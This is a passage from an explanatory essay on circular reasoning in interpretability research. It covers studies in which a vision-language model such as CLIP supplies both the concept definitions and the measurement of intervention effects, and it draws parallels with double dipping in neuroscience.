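# Circularity in Interpretability: When a Model's Own Encoder Defines the Concepts and Measures the Effects

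## How one model comes to supply both the concepts and the measurements

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. It is needed because training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network fits its data, and nobody writes down what the weights end up doing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this research back to the 1980s, when researchers studied how networks spread a concept over many units. In the 2010s researchers inspected single neurons by hand, and today they extract candidate concepts from very large models automatically.

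A researcher who opens up a network finds lists of numbers. Describing them in ordinary language requires a set of concepts, a way to decide which parts of the network go with which concept, and a measure of what happens when those parts change. Vision-language models, which handle images and text together, supply all three. With CLIP, the best known of them, a researcher can turn the word "striped" into a vector, look for the parts of the network that match it, and score the effect of changing those parts, without collecting labels by hand. But when the same model defines the concept and is used to measure the effect, a good score may result from the set-up, and it might have been much the same if the researcher's claim about the network had been false.

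### Images and captions in one space

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, an ordered list of numbers also called an embedding. Both encoders produce vectors of the same length, so a picture and a sentence can be represented as points in the same space.

Training makes the positions meaningful. As OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the task, the network receives an image and must pick out, from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets of text, the one that accompanied it on the internet. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the network encodes a batch of N images and their N captions, and the similarity of every image to every caption is entered in an N × N table, with the true pairs on the diagonal. Training penalises the network when a true pair fails to stand out in its row, which compares the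 image with every caption, or in its column, which compares the caption with every image. The only supervision is which caption came with which image, so the network never receives a definition of "striped". The word's vector settles wherever it best helps to match captions that contain the word with the pictures people post beside them.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

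sim(I, t) = (I · t) / (‖I‖ ‖t‖)

Here I is the image's vector, t is the text's vector, the dot is the inner product, and the double bars denote length. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. These similarities can be used to classify images without further training, so researchers call the method zero-shot. To sort photographs of dogs and cats, one encodes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", then gives each photograph the label whose vector is closer to the photograph's own. A softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, converts the similarities into probabilities.

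The probability CLIP gives a label depends on which other labels are in the list. In one test, OpenAI gave CLIP a list of race categories and a few offensive terms such as "criminal" and "animal", and the model assigned the offensive terms to about 32.3% of the images of people aged 20 or under. When OpenAI added the word "child" to the list, the rate fell to about 8.7%, though the photographs and the encoder were the same. An image can also be close to a word's vector when the thing the word names is absent. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* with a known weakness called the typographic attack, in which CLIP may well classify a picture of something else as a tiger if the word "tiger" is written across it.

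### Concept vectors, features and interventions

The idea of representing a concept as a direction in a network's vector space predates CLIP. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, with stripes and zebras as its running example. An analyst runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network and records a layer's activations (the numbers its units produce). A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of activations, and the concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. To test whether stripes matter to the output "zebra", the analyst computes how that output changes with a tiny step along the vector. The score is the share of zebra images for which the output increases.

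Kim and colleagues also saw that any set of images yields a vector, even a set with nothing in common. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and dropped any concept whose scores they could not distinguish statistically from 0.5. The method is still in use. *FastCAV* (2025) speeds up the computation and again finds that "striped" influences "zebra". In all of this work, the meaning of "striped" comes from photographs that a person chose. With CLIP, researchers can skip the photographs and get a vector by typing the word into the text encoder, but then the meaning comes from CLIP.

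A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that researchers treat as one item to explain. Single neurons make poor candidates, because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to do better by rewriting each activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ f₁(x)·n₁ + f₂(x)·n₂ + … + b

Each n is a fixed direction, each f(x) measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. The SAE is trained to reproduce x accurately while keeping most of the f(x) at or near zero. Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's image encoder, expanding 768 dimensions into 49,152 features, none of which comes with a name.

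An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations. Steering raises or lowers a feature's value. Joseph and colleagues set it to a chosen strength in every patch of the image, then run the rest of the network. Ablation removes the feature, most simply by setting its value to zero. For a concept vector, *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) gives the usual method, which subtracts from the activation a its projection onto the unit-length concept direction w. The result, a − (a · w)w, has no component along w.

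A probe, like the one Kim and colleagues use, is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from a network's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a probe needs a labelling function, an outside rule that assigns the right answer to each input. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), many probes can also reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions. Researchers therefore intervene by removing a direction and observing the output. This often settles whether the network uses that direction, provided that the output they observe is informative.

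### Four jobs in one small study

Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of CLIP's image encoder deal with stripes. The study below and its numbers are invented, but similar steps appear in published work.

The researcher gives the text encoder the phrase "a photo of something striped" and keeps the resulting vector. The researcher then maps the direction of each of an SAE's 49,152 features into the shared space and keeps the twenty features closest to the "striped" vector. Next, the researcher runs 500 photographs, mostly of zebras, through the image encoder twice, once unchanged and once with those twenty features set to zero. Zeroing the features lowers the photographs' average similarity to the "striped" vector from 0.27 to 0.21. The researcher concludes that these are the model's stripe features and that the model relies on them to recognise stripes.

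| Job | What it settles | What did it here |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Which model the claim is about | CLIP's image encoder |
| Source of concepts | What "striped" means | CLIP's text encoder |
| Selector | Which features count as matching | Similarity to CLIP's "striped" vector |
| Scorer | Whether the removal had the predicted effect | Similarity to the same vector |

CLIP fills every role in this procedure. Its image encoder and text encoder are separate networks, but a single training run produced both, with the sole purpose of making their outputs agree, so one can hardly serve as an independent check on the other. The final number is a same-encoder measure, meaning a score computed with the encoder that also defined or selected the concept. The study selected features because they pointed towards a certain vector, so the finding that images point towards it less without those features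 is close to a matter of arithmetic.

If CLIP's vector for "striped" had been closer to "African animal" than to any pattern of lines, the researcher would have selected twenty features for African animals, removed them from photographs of zebras, and seen the "striped" score fall. The paper would have contained much the same figure and the same conclusion, even though the conclusion would have been wrong.

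*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) rewrites CLIP's score for an image and a class as a sum of contributions from named concepts. To check that the concepts matter, it subtracts the largest contributions and treats the average fall in the score as a sign of how strongly the prediction causally depends on them. Since the score is the sum, the fall equals the amount subtracted. The size of the fall shows how far a prediction rests on a few terms, but the test is very likely to be passed whether or not the concepts play a causal role inside CLIP.

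### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Brain researchers encountered a version of this problem well before CLIP existed. A scanner divides the brain into about 100,000 small cubes, called voxels, and a study usually picks out a few of them to analyze. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, gave the name "double dipping" to using the same data to choose the voxels and then to test them. Measurements always contain noise, and some voxels are selected partly because their noise favored the effect. If the test uses the same measurements, that noise is counted again as evidence. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar case with neurons. A treatment leaves a population's average firing rate unchanged, so the researchers group the neurons by their activity before the treatment. The neurons that started low now seem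 to rise, in part because some were measured when their activity happened to be low.

To show how large the effect can get, Kriegeskorte and colleagues applied accepted methods to data they knew contained no signal. They began with a real experiment, in which volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team first used all the recordings to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then split the recordings into halves, trained a simple classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the volunteer's task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The team got equivalent results when they ran the same procedure on randomly generated numbers.

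Once they selected voxels with data independent of the test, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object dropped to about 75% but remained significant. The original task result was therefore an artefact, and the object result was real but inflated. Nobody could have known this from the original figures alone.

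A second demonstration shows that careful statistics during selection do not prevent the problem. The team simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They searched for voxels more active in A than in D, corrected properly for the number of tests, and found the region in the right place. They then used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, but the test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, four times the expected rate.

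The team found at least one such analysis in 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers that appeared in five leading journals in 2008, and another 14% gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the main claims of all these papers were false, since a paper may not depend on its distorted result, and some distortions are small. They define a circular analysis as one "whose assumptions distort its results", which allows for degrees of circularity. In the worst case, the assumptions alone determine the results, but more often the results still reflect the data, with some distortion.

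Their standard remedy is to select on one part of the data and test on another. This would not help the stripe study, because the researcher chose the twenty features by comparing directions, without using any photographs. There are no data to split, and the "striped" score would fall on fresh photographs just as it did on the old ones. Both stages use the same encoder, so they share any error in how it represents stripes. Testing on new photographs would not remove that error, because a new sample only averages out noise.

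A later paper, Rubinov's *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023), fits this case better. It defines a circular analysis as one that tests a model in a way that almost invariably accepts it, and then accepts the model because of the test. Double dipping is one form, a circular analysis of noise. Rubinov's subject is the circular analysis of knowledge, in which a study rediscovers something already known under a new name. His example is a photograph of a male duck with its head thrown back in a courtship display, which from the right angle resembles a skvader, the winged hare of Swedish legend. A researcher who doesn't consider ducks can use sound statistics to show that the picture matches a skvader better than, in The Transmitter's retelling, a rabbit, a cat or a fox. The researcher's mistake is to compare the new hypothesis with a strawman instead of a benchmark that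 includes everything already known. Rubinov estimates that more than 3,000 network neuroscience studies over a decade have this flaw, but this is one author's estimate, and researchers in the field still disagree about what the benchmark should contain.

In the stripe study, the strawman is the hypothesis that removing the features does nothing. Removing almost any features that point towards the "striped" vector will refute it. The benchmark is the known fact that the researcher picked the features because they point that way, and compared with that, the drop from 0.27 to 0.21 may not be a discovery. *False perfection in machine prediction* (2021) describes a similar problem in ordinary machine learning, in which a predictor achieves very high accuracy because one of its inputs has a fixed relation to the labels it has to predict. This relation is legitimate, unlike an accidental leak such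 as patient numbers that reveal which hospital a scan came from, but the prediction is still uninformative.

### When one encoder may do every job

Using CLIP to study CLIP can still be appropriate, depending on the claim. "Removing these twenty features lowers the average similarity between these images and CLIP's 'striped' vector by 0.06" is a claim about CLIP's own geometry, so only CLIP can provide evidence for it. Such a claim can also be useful. If a company sorts its picture library by CLIP similarity, anyone who wants to change the sorting needs to know which features affect the similarity scores.

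CLIP also fills all four positions in the steering experiments of Joseph and colleagues, but this is mostly not a problem because they set out to measure how strongly a feature affects CLIP's own output. They encoded a vocabulary of 5,000 words with CLIP's text encoder, raised SAE features to a high strength one at a time, and recorded how CLIP's probabilities over the vocabulary shifted. Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 passed their threshold for "steerable", and about 100 could send all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". The researchers note that a feature that raises "carrot" and "organization" equally can score as well as one that raises two related words, and that a feature that seems to do nothing may represent something the 5,000 words do not cover.

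Showing that a feature moves an image towards CLIP's vector for "striped" is not enough to show that the feature "represents stripes" or "is how the model recognises stripes". Those further claims are about stripes themselves, which exist outside CLIP. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* makes the related point that a feature labelled "honesty" because it matches one set of annotated examples might match a different label if the contrasting examples were changed. The ablation does cause CLIP's score to fall, but this supports the claim that it impairs the recognition of stripes only as far as the score tracks stripes.

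A workable test for circularity is to ask which fact from outside the encoder could have contradicted the claim. A claim about the encoder's geometry needs no such fact. But if a study makes a claim about what a feature means or causes, and no outside fact could have counted against it at any stage, the study is circular, however large its numbers. This test applies the demand for falsifiability to a single experiment. Barez and colleagues note a growing call for interpretability to produce falsifiable claims, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on falsifiability and two other standards. SAEs and probes both get a "maybe" for falsifiability. That seems about right, since the answer depends less on the method than on where a given study gets its labels and scores.

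Joseph and colleagues report a contrasting experiment in the same paper. CLIP relies on hair colour when it guesses whether a celebrity photograph shows a man or a woman. To reduce this reliance, they divided the training photographs by the dataset's own annotation for blond hair, selected the SAE features that were more active on the blond photographs, and set them to zero. They then measured CLIP's accuracy against annotated gender on held-out photographs, with random ablations as a control. CLIP still did the classifying, but both the definition of "blond" and the correct answers came from outside it. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 77.78% to 81.11% at the best layers. These figures are for the best SAE at each layer, so they may slightly overstate the benefit. On a companion task, telling waterbirds from landbirds against misleading backgrounds, the gain at the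 best layer was about two percentage points, and at seven of the twelve layers the ablation did not change the worst group's accuracy of 22.43%.

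## Naming features with a vision-language model's text encoder

Most concepts have no human annotations like those in the hair-colour experiment. An older method, Network Dissection, names a neuron by comparing where it is active with image regions that people have outlined and labelled, so it can only find concepts people have labelled. CLIP's text encoder removes this limit. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers developed four main ways to use it, and later methods reuse parts of them. All four use CLIP to define what the words mean and a procedure to decide which part of a network gets which word.

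### Matching neurons to words

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, name the neurons of vision networks other than CLIP. Their method takes the network, a set of unlabelled probe images and a vocabulary, by default the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP encodes every image and every word, and the inner product of image i and word j goes into a table:

P(i, j) = Iᵢ · Tⱼ

The researchers then run the same images through the network under study and record how active neuron k is on each one. The neuron now has a column of activations, and each word has a column of CLIP scores for the same images. They label the neuron with the word whose column best matches the neuron's.

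The measure of fit matters a great deal. Cosine similarity between the columns works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. The measure that Oikarinen and Weng prefer builds on the set Bₖ of images that activate the neuron most:

score(t, k) = log p(t | Bₖ) − λ log p(t)

The first term is high if CLIP gives the word t a high probability, relative to all the words in the vocabulary, on every image in the set. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises words that also fit the top images of many other neurons in the layer. The final version uses only the top 100 images and gives each slightly less weight than the one ranked above it.

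The last layer of a classifier allows a check that does not depend on CLIP, because each neuron there stands for a named class. When the vocabulary was the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method chose the right name for 95.0% of the last-layer neurons in a network trained on ImageNet. With cosine similarity, accuracy was 15.9%. The 95.0% result is good evidence that CLIP's word scores can identify what a neuron responds to, but the conditions were favourable because the right answer was always in the vocabulary and the probe images also came from ImageNet. With probe images from CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset, accuracy fell to 46.2%.

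CIFAR-100 contains no birds, but in the harder condition the method still correctly named the neurons for two species of heron, using pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. CLIP's score for a heron apparently rises on things that only resemble one. That helped here, but it also means a neuron can get a label, right or wrong, when no image shows what the label names.

Neurons in the hidden layers have no official names to compare the descriptions with. Oikarinen and Weng evaluated the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen neurons and found that 65.5% were a good match. They caution that the method works well only on images and concepts that CLIP handles well, which may rule out specialised material such as astronomical images.

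### Describing attention heads with sentences

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, turned the text encoder on CLIP's own image encoder. They studied the version built as a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, units that collect information from across the patches, and every head adds its output to a running total. The final image vector is therefore a sum:

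image vector = contribution of head 1 + contribution of head 2 + … + other terms

The heads in the last four layers account for most of the direct effect on the result. Their contributions are vectors in the shared space, so one can compare them directly with encoded sentences.

The algorithm, TextSpan, starts with a head's contributions to many images and a pool of 3,498 sentences from ChatGPT. It takes the inner product of every sentence with every contribution and picks the sentence whose values vary most from image to image. It then removes that sentence's direction from the contributions and the other sentences, so that the next pick captures variation that earlier picks did not, and repeats the search up to 60 times. For one head, the top picks included "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and the researchers concluded that it specialises in shapes. Other heads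 seemed to deal with colours, counting or places.

To test the descriptions, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each late head's contribution with its projection onto the head's 60 sentence directions and replaced everything else with averages. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 72.77%, and the sentences did better than common single words or random directions. This shows that the directions together preserve most of what the classifier needs. It does not test the individual names, because accuracy depends only on the vectors. Shuffling the sentences among a head's 60 vectors could make every name wrong without changing the accuracy.

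After a first round, the researchers expanded the pool by asking ChatGPT for more sentences about specific patterns they had found, such as colours. A head that responds to colour and several other things will look more like a pure colour head if the pool contains many sentences about colour.

The better evidence for the names comes from Waterbirds, the bird task with misleading backgrounds. Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, selected by hand the heads that seemed to deal with location, and replaced those heads' contributions with averages. In one CLIP model, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, while the best of five trials with random heads reached 57.7%. The gain was much smaller in the largest model they tried, from 37.2% to 43.3%. The dataset supplied the correct answers, so this test could have shown that the names were wrong. The result supports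 a coarse label like "location" more than it supports any particular description.

### Writing an image as a short list of words

The method in Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describes a whole image vector instead of a neuron or a head. It resembles an SAE, but each dictionary entry is CLIP's vector for a word or a two-word phrase, so the entries have names from the start. The dictionary holds 10,000 words and 5,000 phrases that are common in the image captions on which many CLIP models train. For an image vector z and a dictionary C, the method looks for the weights w that minimise

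‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every weight at or above zero

The first term penalizes the difference between the image vector and the weighted sum of the word vectors. The second term is the sum of the weights, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero, leaving perhaps 5 to 20 words. Image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of CLIP's space, so the researchers first subtract the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector.

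Bhalla and colleagues set out conditions under which such a list exists. An image must contain few concepts, CLIP must encode only meaningful content, concept vectors must combine by addition, and the image and text encoders must represent concepts in the same way. They do not claim that CLIP meets these conditions exactly. To test the addition condition, they placed two pictures on one canvas and approximated the canvas's vector with a weighted sum of the two pictures' vectors. The weights were close to one half each, as they had hoped, and the cosine similarity between the approximation and the real vector was about 0.76.

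The full method's word lists preserved much of CLIP's classification accuracy, far more than lists drawn from a dictionary of random vectors. But the vectors rebuilt from the word lists often had no higher cosine similarity to the originals than those rebuilt from the random dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is noise without meaning, which would violate their second condition. Some of it could equally be content that no word in the dictionary covers, and cosine similarity cannot distinguish the two.

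The researchers confirmed several of the lists by looking at the photographs. "Lilac flowers" appeared in the list for monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the butterfly pictures they checked had purple flowers. But "doll" was the seventh most common concept for photographs of people in kimonos, even though every picture showed a real person. They attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in its training captions. The list may well describe CLIP's vector accurately while misdescribing the photographs, and finding such an error requires looking at the photographs themselves.

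### Carrying the words over to other networks

Most vision networks have no text encoder. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Text2Concept*, get around this by learning a linear map from another network's vectors into CLIP's space. If f(x) is the network's vector for an image x and M(x) is CLIP's vector for the same image, training finds the matrix W and the offset d that minimise the average of

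‖W f(x) + d − M(x)‖²

over a set of images, in their case ImageNet. Afterwards one can compare the mapped vector of any image with CLIP's vector for "striped", and the network seems to have acquired a vocabulary.

Moayeri and colleagues argue that such a simple map "minimally changes the content" of the network's representation. A linear map can only form weighted sums of numbers the network has already produced, but training those weights to predict CLIP's vectors can add content. For example, a network might recognise zebras by their outline and have no information about stripes. Nearly every zebra in the training images is striped, so CLIP's vectors for those images point partly towards "striped", and the best-fitting map will turn a zebra's outline into a vector that does the same. The network would then score well on "striped" because of a correlation that the map learned from CLIP.

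Their main test of concepts used RIVAL10, a dataset in which people have annotated 28 attributes. The mapped scores predicted these human labels with an average AUROC of 0.8. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing would give 0.5. However, the attributes are so closely tied to the classes that a linear classifier can predict the class from the attribute labels alone with 94.5% accuracy. A network that recognised only the class could therefore predict many attributes reasonably well.

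Researchers still use these maps. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) learn one map into CLIP's space and another back, and run a sanity check on both. They measure a concept's strength in an image as the cosine between the image's vector and the concept's, then erase concepts and test whether the classifier's answer changes. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the answer when all the others are erased. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the answer.

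This design improves on the stripe study because, for two of the three models (the third is CLIP itself), it measures the effect by the classifier's own decision, without CLIP. If erasing a direction changes the classifier's answer, the classifier probably depended on that direction. But the claim that the direction means "harbour" still depends on CLIP's text encoder and on the map, and the change of answer does not test that claim. Canizales and colleagues also note that erasing one concept may in practice alter the strength of others.

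In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (July 2026) assign the names even earlier. They ask a language model for about 25 visual concepts per class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. They then draw a small red circle at each position in an image in turn and use CLIP to score every concept there, which produces a map of where each concept seems to be. They keep these maps fixed and learn, for each map, the matching direction in the classifier's activations. Every direction therefore has a name before anyone knows what it encodes, whereas other methods break the activations into parts first and name the parts afterwards.

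Akash and colleagues report that removing the most important concepts damages the classifier's predictions, with a score of 0.902 on ImageNet, and that the score falls sharply without CLIP's fixed maps. The maps therefore seem to guide the method towards directions that matter to the classifier. But FACE, an earlier method whose parts have no names, scores 0.939 on the same test. A high score evidently does not require correct names, so it cannot be evidence that the names are correct.

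### A nearest word always exists

CLIP-Dissect gives a neuron the best-fitting word in the vocabulary, however poor the fit. TextSpan picks as many sentences as the researcher requests, and a map into CLIP's space produces a "striped" score for any image and any network. If the vocabulary has no word for stripes, a neuron that responds to them might be labeled "zebra" or "barcode", and nothing in the output would show that the label is a substitute.

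The choice of vocabulary can have a large effect. When Oikarinen and Weng used common English words instead of the ImageNet class names, the average similarity between the chosen label and the true class name, measured by a separate sentence encoder, fell from 0.97 to 0.53, and to 0.42 with only 3,000 words. Bhalla and colleagues found that their dictionary lacked many animal species, such as the red-breasted merganser, and that accuracy on ImageNet rose significantly once they added the class names. In both cases the researchers knew what was missing because the classes had names, but they would not know this for a hidden feature.

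A larger vocabulary is only a partial solution, because adding candidates also improves the best match by chance. A vocabulary generated by a language model has a different weakness, which is that it contains the features one would expect a classifier to use. If a classifier recognised cats by a photographer's watermark, a vocabulary of ears, eyes and whiskers would probably still produce an explanation in those terms.

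Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and offer three possible reasons why some heads in their study had no clear role. The head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right description, or several heads may have a role only in combination. The algorithm returns a list of sentences in all three cases.

### Whether the concept is in the picture

Even when the vocabulary contains the right word, the word's vector has to represent what the word means. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on a list of named concepts, then predicts the class from those scores alone, so a person can see which concepts led to the prediction. Early versions learned the concepts from human annotations. Many newer ones use CLIP's similarity scores instead,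 which makes sense only if a high score for "beak" means the image contains a beak.

The researchers chose pairs of classes and a concept that is strongly linked to the first class and absent from the second. They compared three groups of images: the first class with the concept visible, the first class without it, and the second class. They used human annotations to identify which images showed the concept. The datasets were ImageNet with labelled object parts, MonumAI with architectural elements, and CUB with bird parts. For each pair of classes and its concept, they drew random images ten times and computed each group's average CLIP score for the concept. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the group without the concept scored higher than the group with it.

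| Dataset | First class, concept present | First class, concept absent | Second class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. On ImageNet, having the concept raises an image's score by 0.17, while belonging to the right class raises it by 4.36 even when the concept is missing. On CUB, images without the concept score very slightly higher than those with it, and the failure rate of 0.50 equals chance. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that CLIP relies heavily on associations with the class rather than on visual evidence for the concept.

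These are hard cases because the concepts are mostly parts of objects, which can be small, and the researchers deliberately chose ones with strong links to a class. CLIP might do better with a texture that covers half the picture, such as stripes. But people use concepts with strong links to a class in concept bottleneck models, and the zebra photographs in the stripe study raise the same problem. Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a remedy that builds on the decomposition into heads and patches and tries to separate the object's contribution to the score from that of its surroundings.

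Concept leakage is a closely related fault in models that do learn from annotated concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage using mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity contains about another. If a model's score for a concept contains more information about the class than the concept's true presence or absence does, information about the class has leaked into the score. Information about other concepts can leak in the same way. In the paper's medical example, a score for a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) also contains information about its stage (how far it has spread).

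In a small experiment with two concepts and two classes, Parisini and colleagues trained one model whose concept scores could only be 0 or 1 and had no contact with the class labels, which rules out leakage. In other models, the scores could take any value between 0 and 1, and training also adjusted them to help predict the class. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the class than like the concept. Concept accuracy is a poor test for leakage, because a model with moderate leakage identified the concepts about as accurately as the model with none. A better test is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones. If the class predictions then get worse, the model was using something other than the concepts.

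CLIP's scores arise differently, because CLIP was not trained on the classes of a particular bottleneck model. Still, the scores that Kazmierczak and colleagues report have the defining property of leakage, because they reveal the class even when the concept is absent. A high score for "beak", for example, is mostly evidence that the image shows a bird, whether or not its beak is visible.

### The choice of images

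Even when concepts are defined by human labels, the name a neuron gets can depend on which labelled images are used. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier with two sets of labelled probe images, ADE20k and Pascal. None of the methods they tested uses CLIP. Of 123 neurons they labelled with Network Dissection, 60 got very different names from the two sets. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

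They also trained concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced, for 32 concepts on each dataset. The vectors predicted the concepts well, but the average cosine between a concept's two vectors was only 0.078, so they were nearly perpendicular. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the make-up of the datasets is the cause. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and the explanation produced with Pascal for why the network recognises a corn field includes "dog".

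A vector from a text encoder avoids part of this problem, because the phrase "a photo of something striped" gives the same vector every time. But a consistent definition can still be wrong, and the naming methods still depend on images in other ways. CLIP-Dissect needs probe images, as its fall from 95.0% to 46.2% illustrates. TextSpan's choices depend on the images that produced the head's contributions, SpLiCE subtracts an average over a particular dataset, and a linear map learns whatever correlations its training images contain. At a minimum, a researcher could repeat the naming with a different set of images and report how many names change.

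Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts in explanations are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they are meant to explain, which fits the findings about CLIP. For example, one explanation for "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The explanation suggests that the network finds these parts first and infers the room from them, but it could just as well recognise the room directly.

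### Names that people have judged

One way to check names is to ask people. Bhalla and colleagues showed participants twenty random ImageNet photographs, each with explanations from two methods. Each explanation listed the six most important concepts for the photograph. Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how relevant the concepts were to the image and to the model's prediction, and how informative they were. They significantly preferred SpLiCE to two earlier methods on relevance to the image and on informativeness.

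These ratings independently check whether the words suit the photographs, but they provide little evidence about whether the words describe what CLIP's image vector contained or what the model used. The participants saw only pictures and words, so they could judge relevance to the prediction only by what seemed plausible to them. Someone who had looked at the photographs and never run CLIP might have written a list that received even better ratings.

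The study also included only photographs that the model had classified correctly, where a sensible list of words is most likely to look right. The ratings compare methods, so they do not measure the share of words that were wrong. To measure that, the researchers would have had to ask about each word separately and mix in words from other images to detect participants who accepted any plausible word.

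## Why some interventions succeed by construction

Human ratings cannot establish whether a network relies on a concept, so researchers usually test that with an intervention. In the invented stripe study, the fall in the "striped" score from 0.27 to 0.21 followed almost entirely from arithmetic. The calculations below use made-up vectors to illustrate how good a result can look when the concept vector means nothing.

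### Editing with the vector that does the scoring

Let x be an image's vector and t the vector for "striped", both of length 1, with a cosine c of 0.25. The researcher steers the image by adding α times t and then rescales the result to length 1. The new cosine with t is

(c + α) / √(1 + 2αc + α²)

With α = 0.5 this is 0.75 / √1.5, or 0.61. The formula depends only on c and α, so the score would rise from 0.25 to 0.61 whether t stood for "African animal" or for nothing. For any positive α, the score must rise unless the two vectors already lie on the same line.

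If we add half of a random direction at right angles to x, the image's cosine with that direction rises from 0 to 0.5 / √1.25, or 0.45. This is larger than the gain of 0.36 for "striped", so a larger gain is not evidence that a concept is more meaningful.

Removal is even more predictable, because projecting t out of x changes its inner product with t from c to exactly 0 for every image and every t.

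The stripe study removed features instead of projecting out t. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction nᵢ in the shared space, removing twenty features lowers the inner product with t by

f₁(n₁ · t) + f₂(n₂ · t) + … + f₂₀(n₂₀ · t)

The strengths in a typical SAE are never negative, and the researcher picked the features because nᵢ · t was large, so no term can be negative. Suppose each of the 20 features has a cosine of 0.3 with "striped" and an average strength of 0.01. Ignoring the small change in the vector's length, the fall is then 20 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.06, the same figure as in the stripe study.

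### When the edit comes early and the score comes late

These results hold when nothing but simple addition lies between the edit and the score. If the researcher edits an early layer, the remaining layers process the edited activations, and the change that reaches the end may point somewhere else. Suppose this change still has length 0.5 and has a cosine of ρ with t, while the rest of it is at right angles to both x and t. The final score is then

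(0.25 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + 0.25ρ)

This gives 0.61 when ρ is 1, 0.43 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.22 when ρ is 0. When ρ is below about 0.06, the edit lowers the score. The experiment can now fail, so a success gives some information about the layers in between.

In a transformer, part of the guarantee still holds because the running total carries an early edit to the end unless later layers cancel it. If the added direction points towards t once it is mapped into the shared space, some of the rise in the final score is built in. A researcher can also restore the guarantee by choosing the direction for its effect on that score, for example by trying thousands of features and reporting the ones that worked.

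When Joseph and colleagues steered CLIP's features one at a time, without first matching them to words, most failed to pass the threshold. Such failures tend to occur when an intervention isn't guaranteed to succeed. But even a success shows only that the early activations causally affect CLIP's "striped" score, which may still track African animals rather than stripes.

### Choosing the best match from a large pool

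Selection can create an apparent match where there is none. The cosines between randomly drawn directions in d dimensions average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 512 dimensions that is about 0.044, so a single unrelated word will rarely score above 0.1. But a naming method keeps the best word, and the expected best score grows with the vocabulary:

| Unrelated words in the pool | Expected best cosine |
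|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 |

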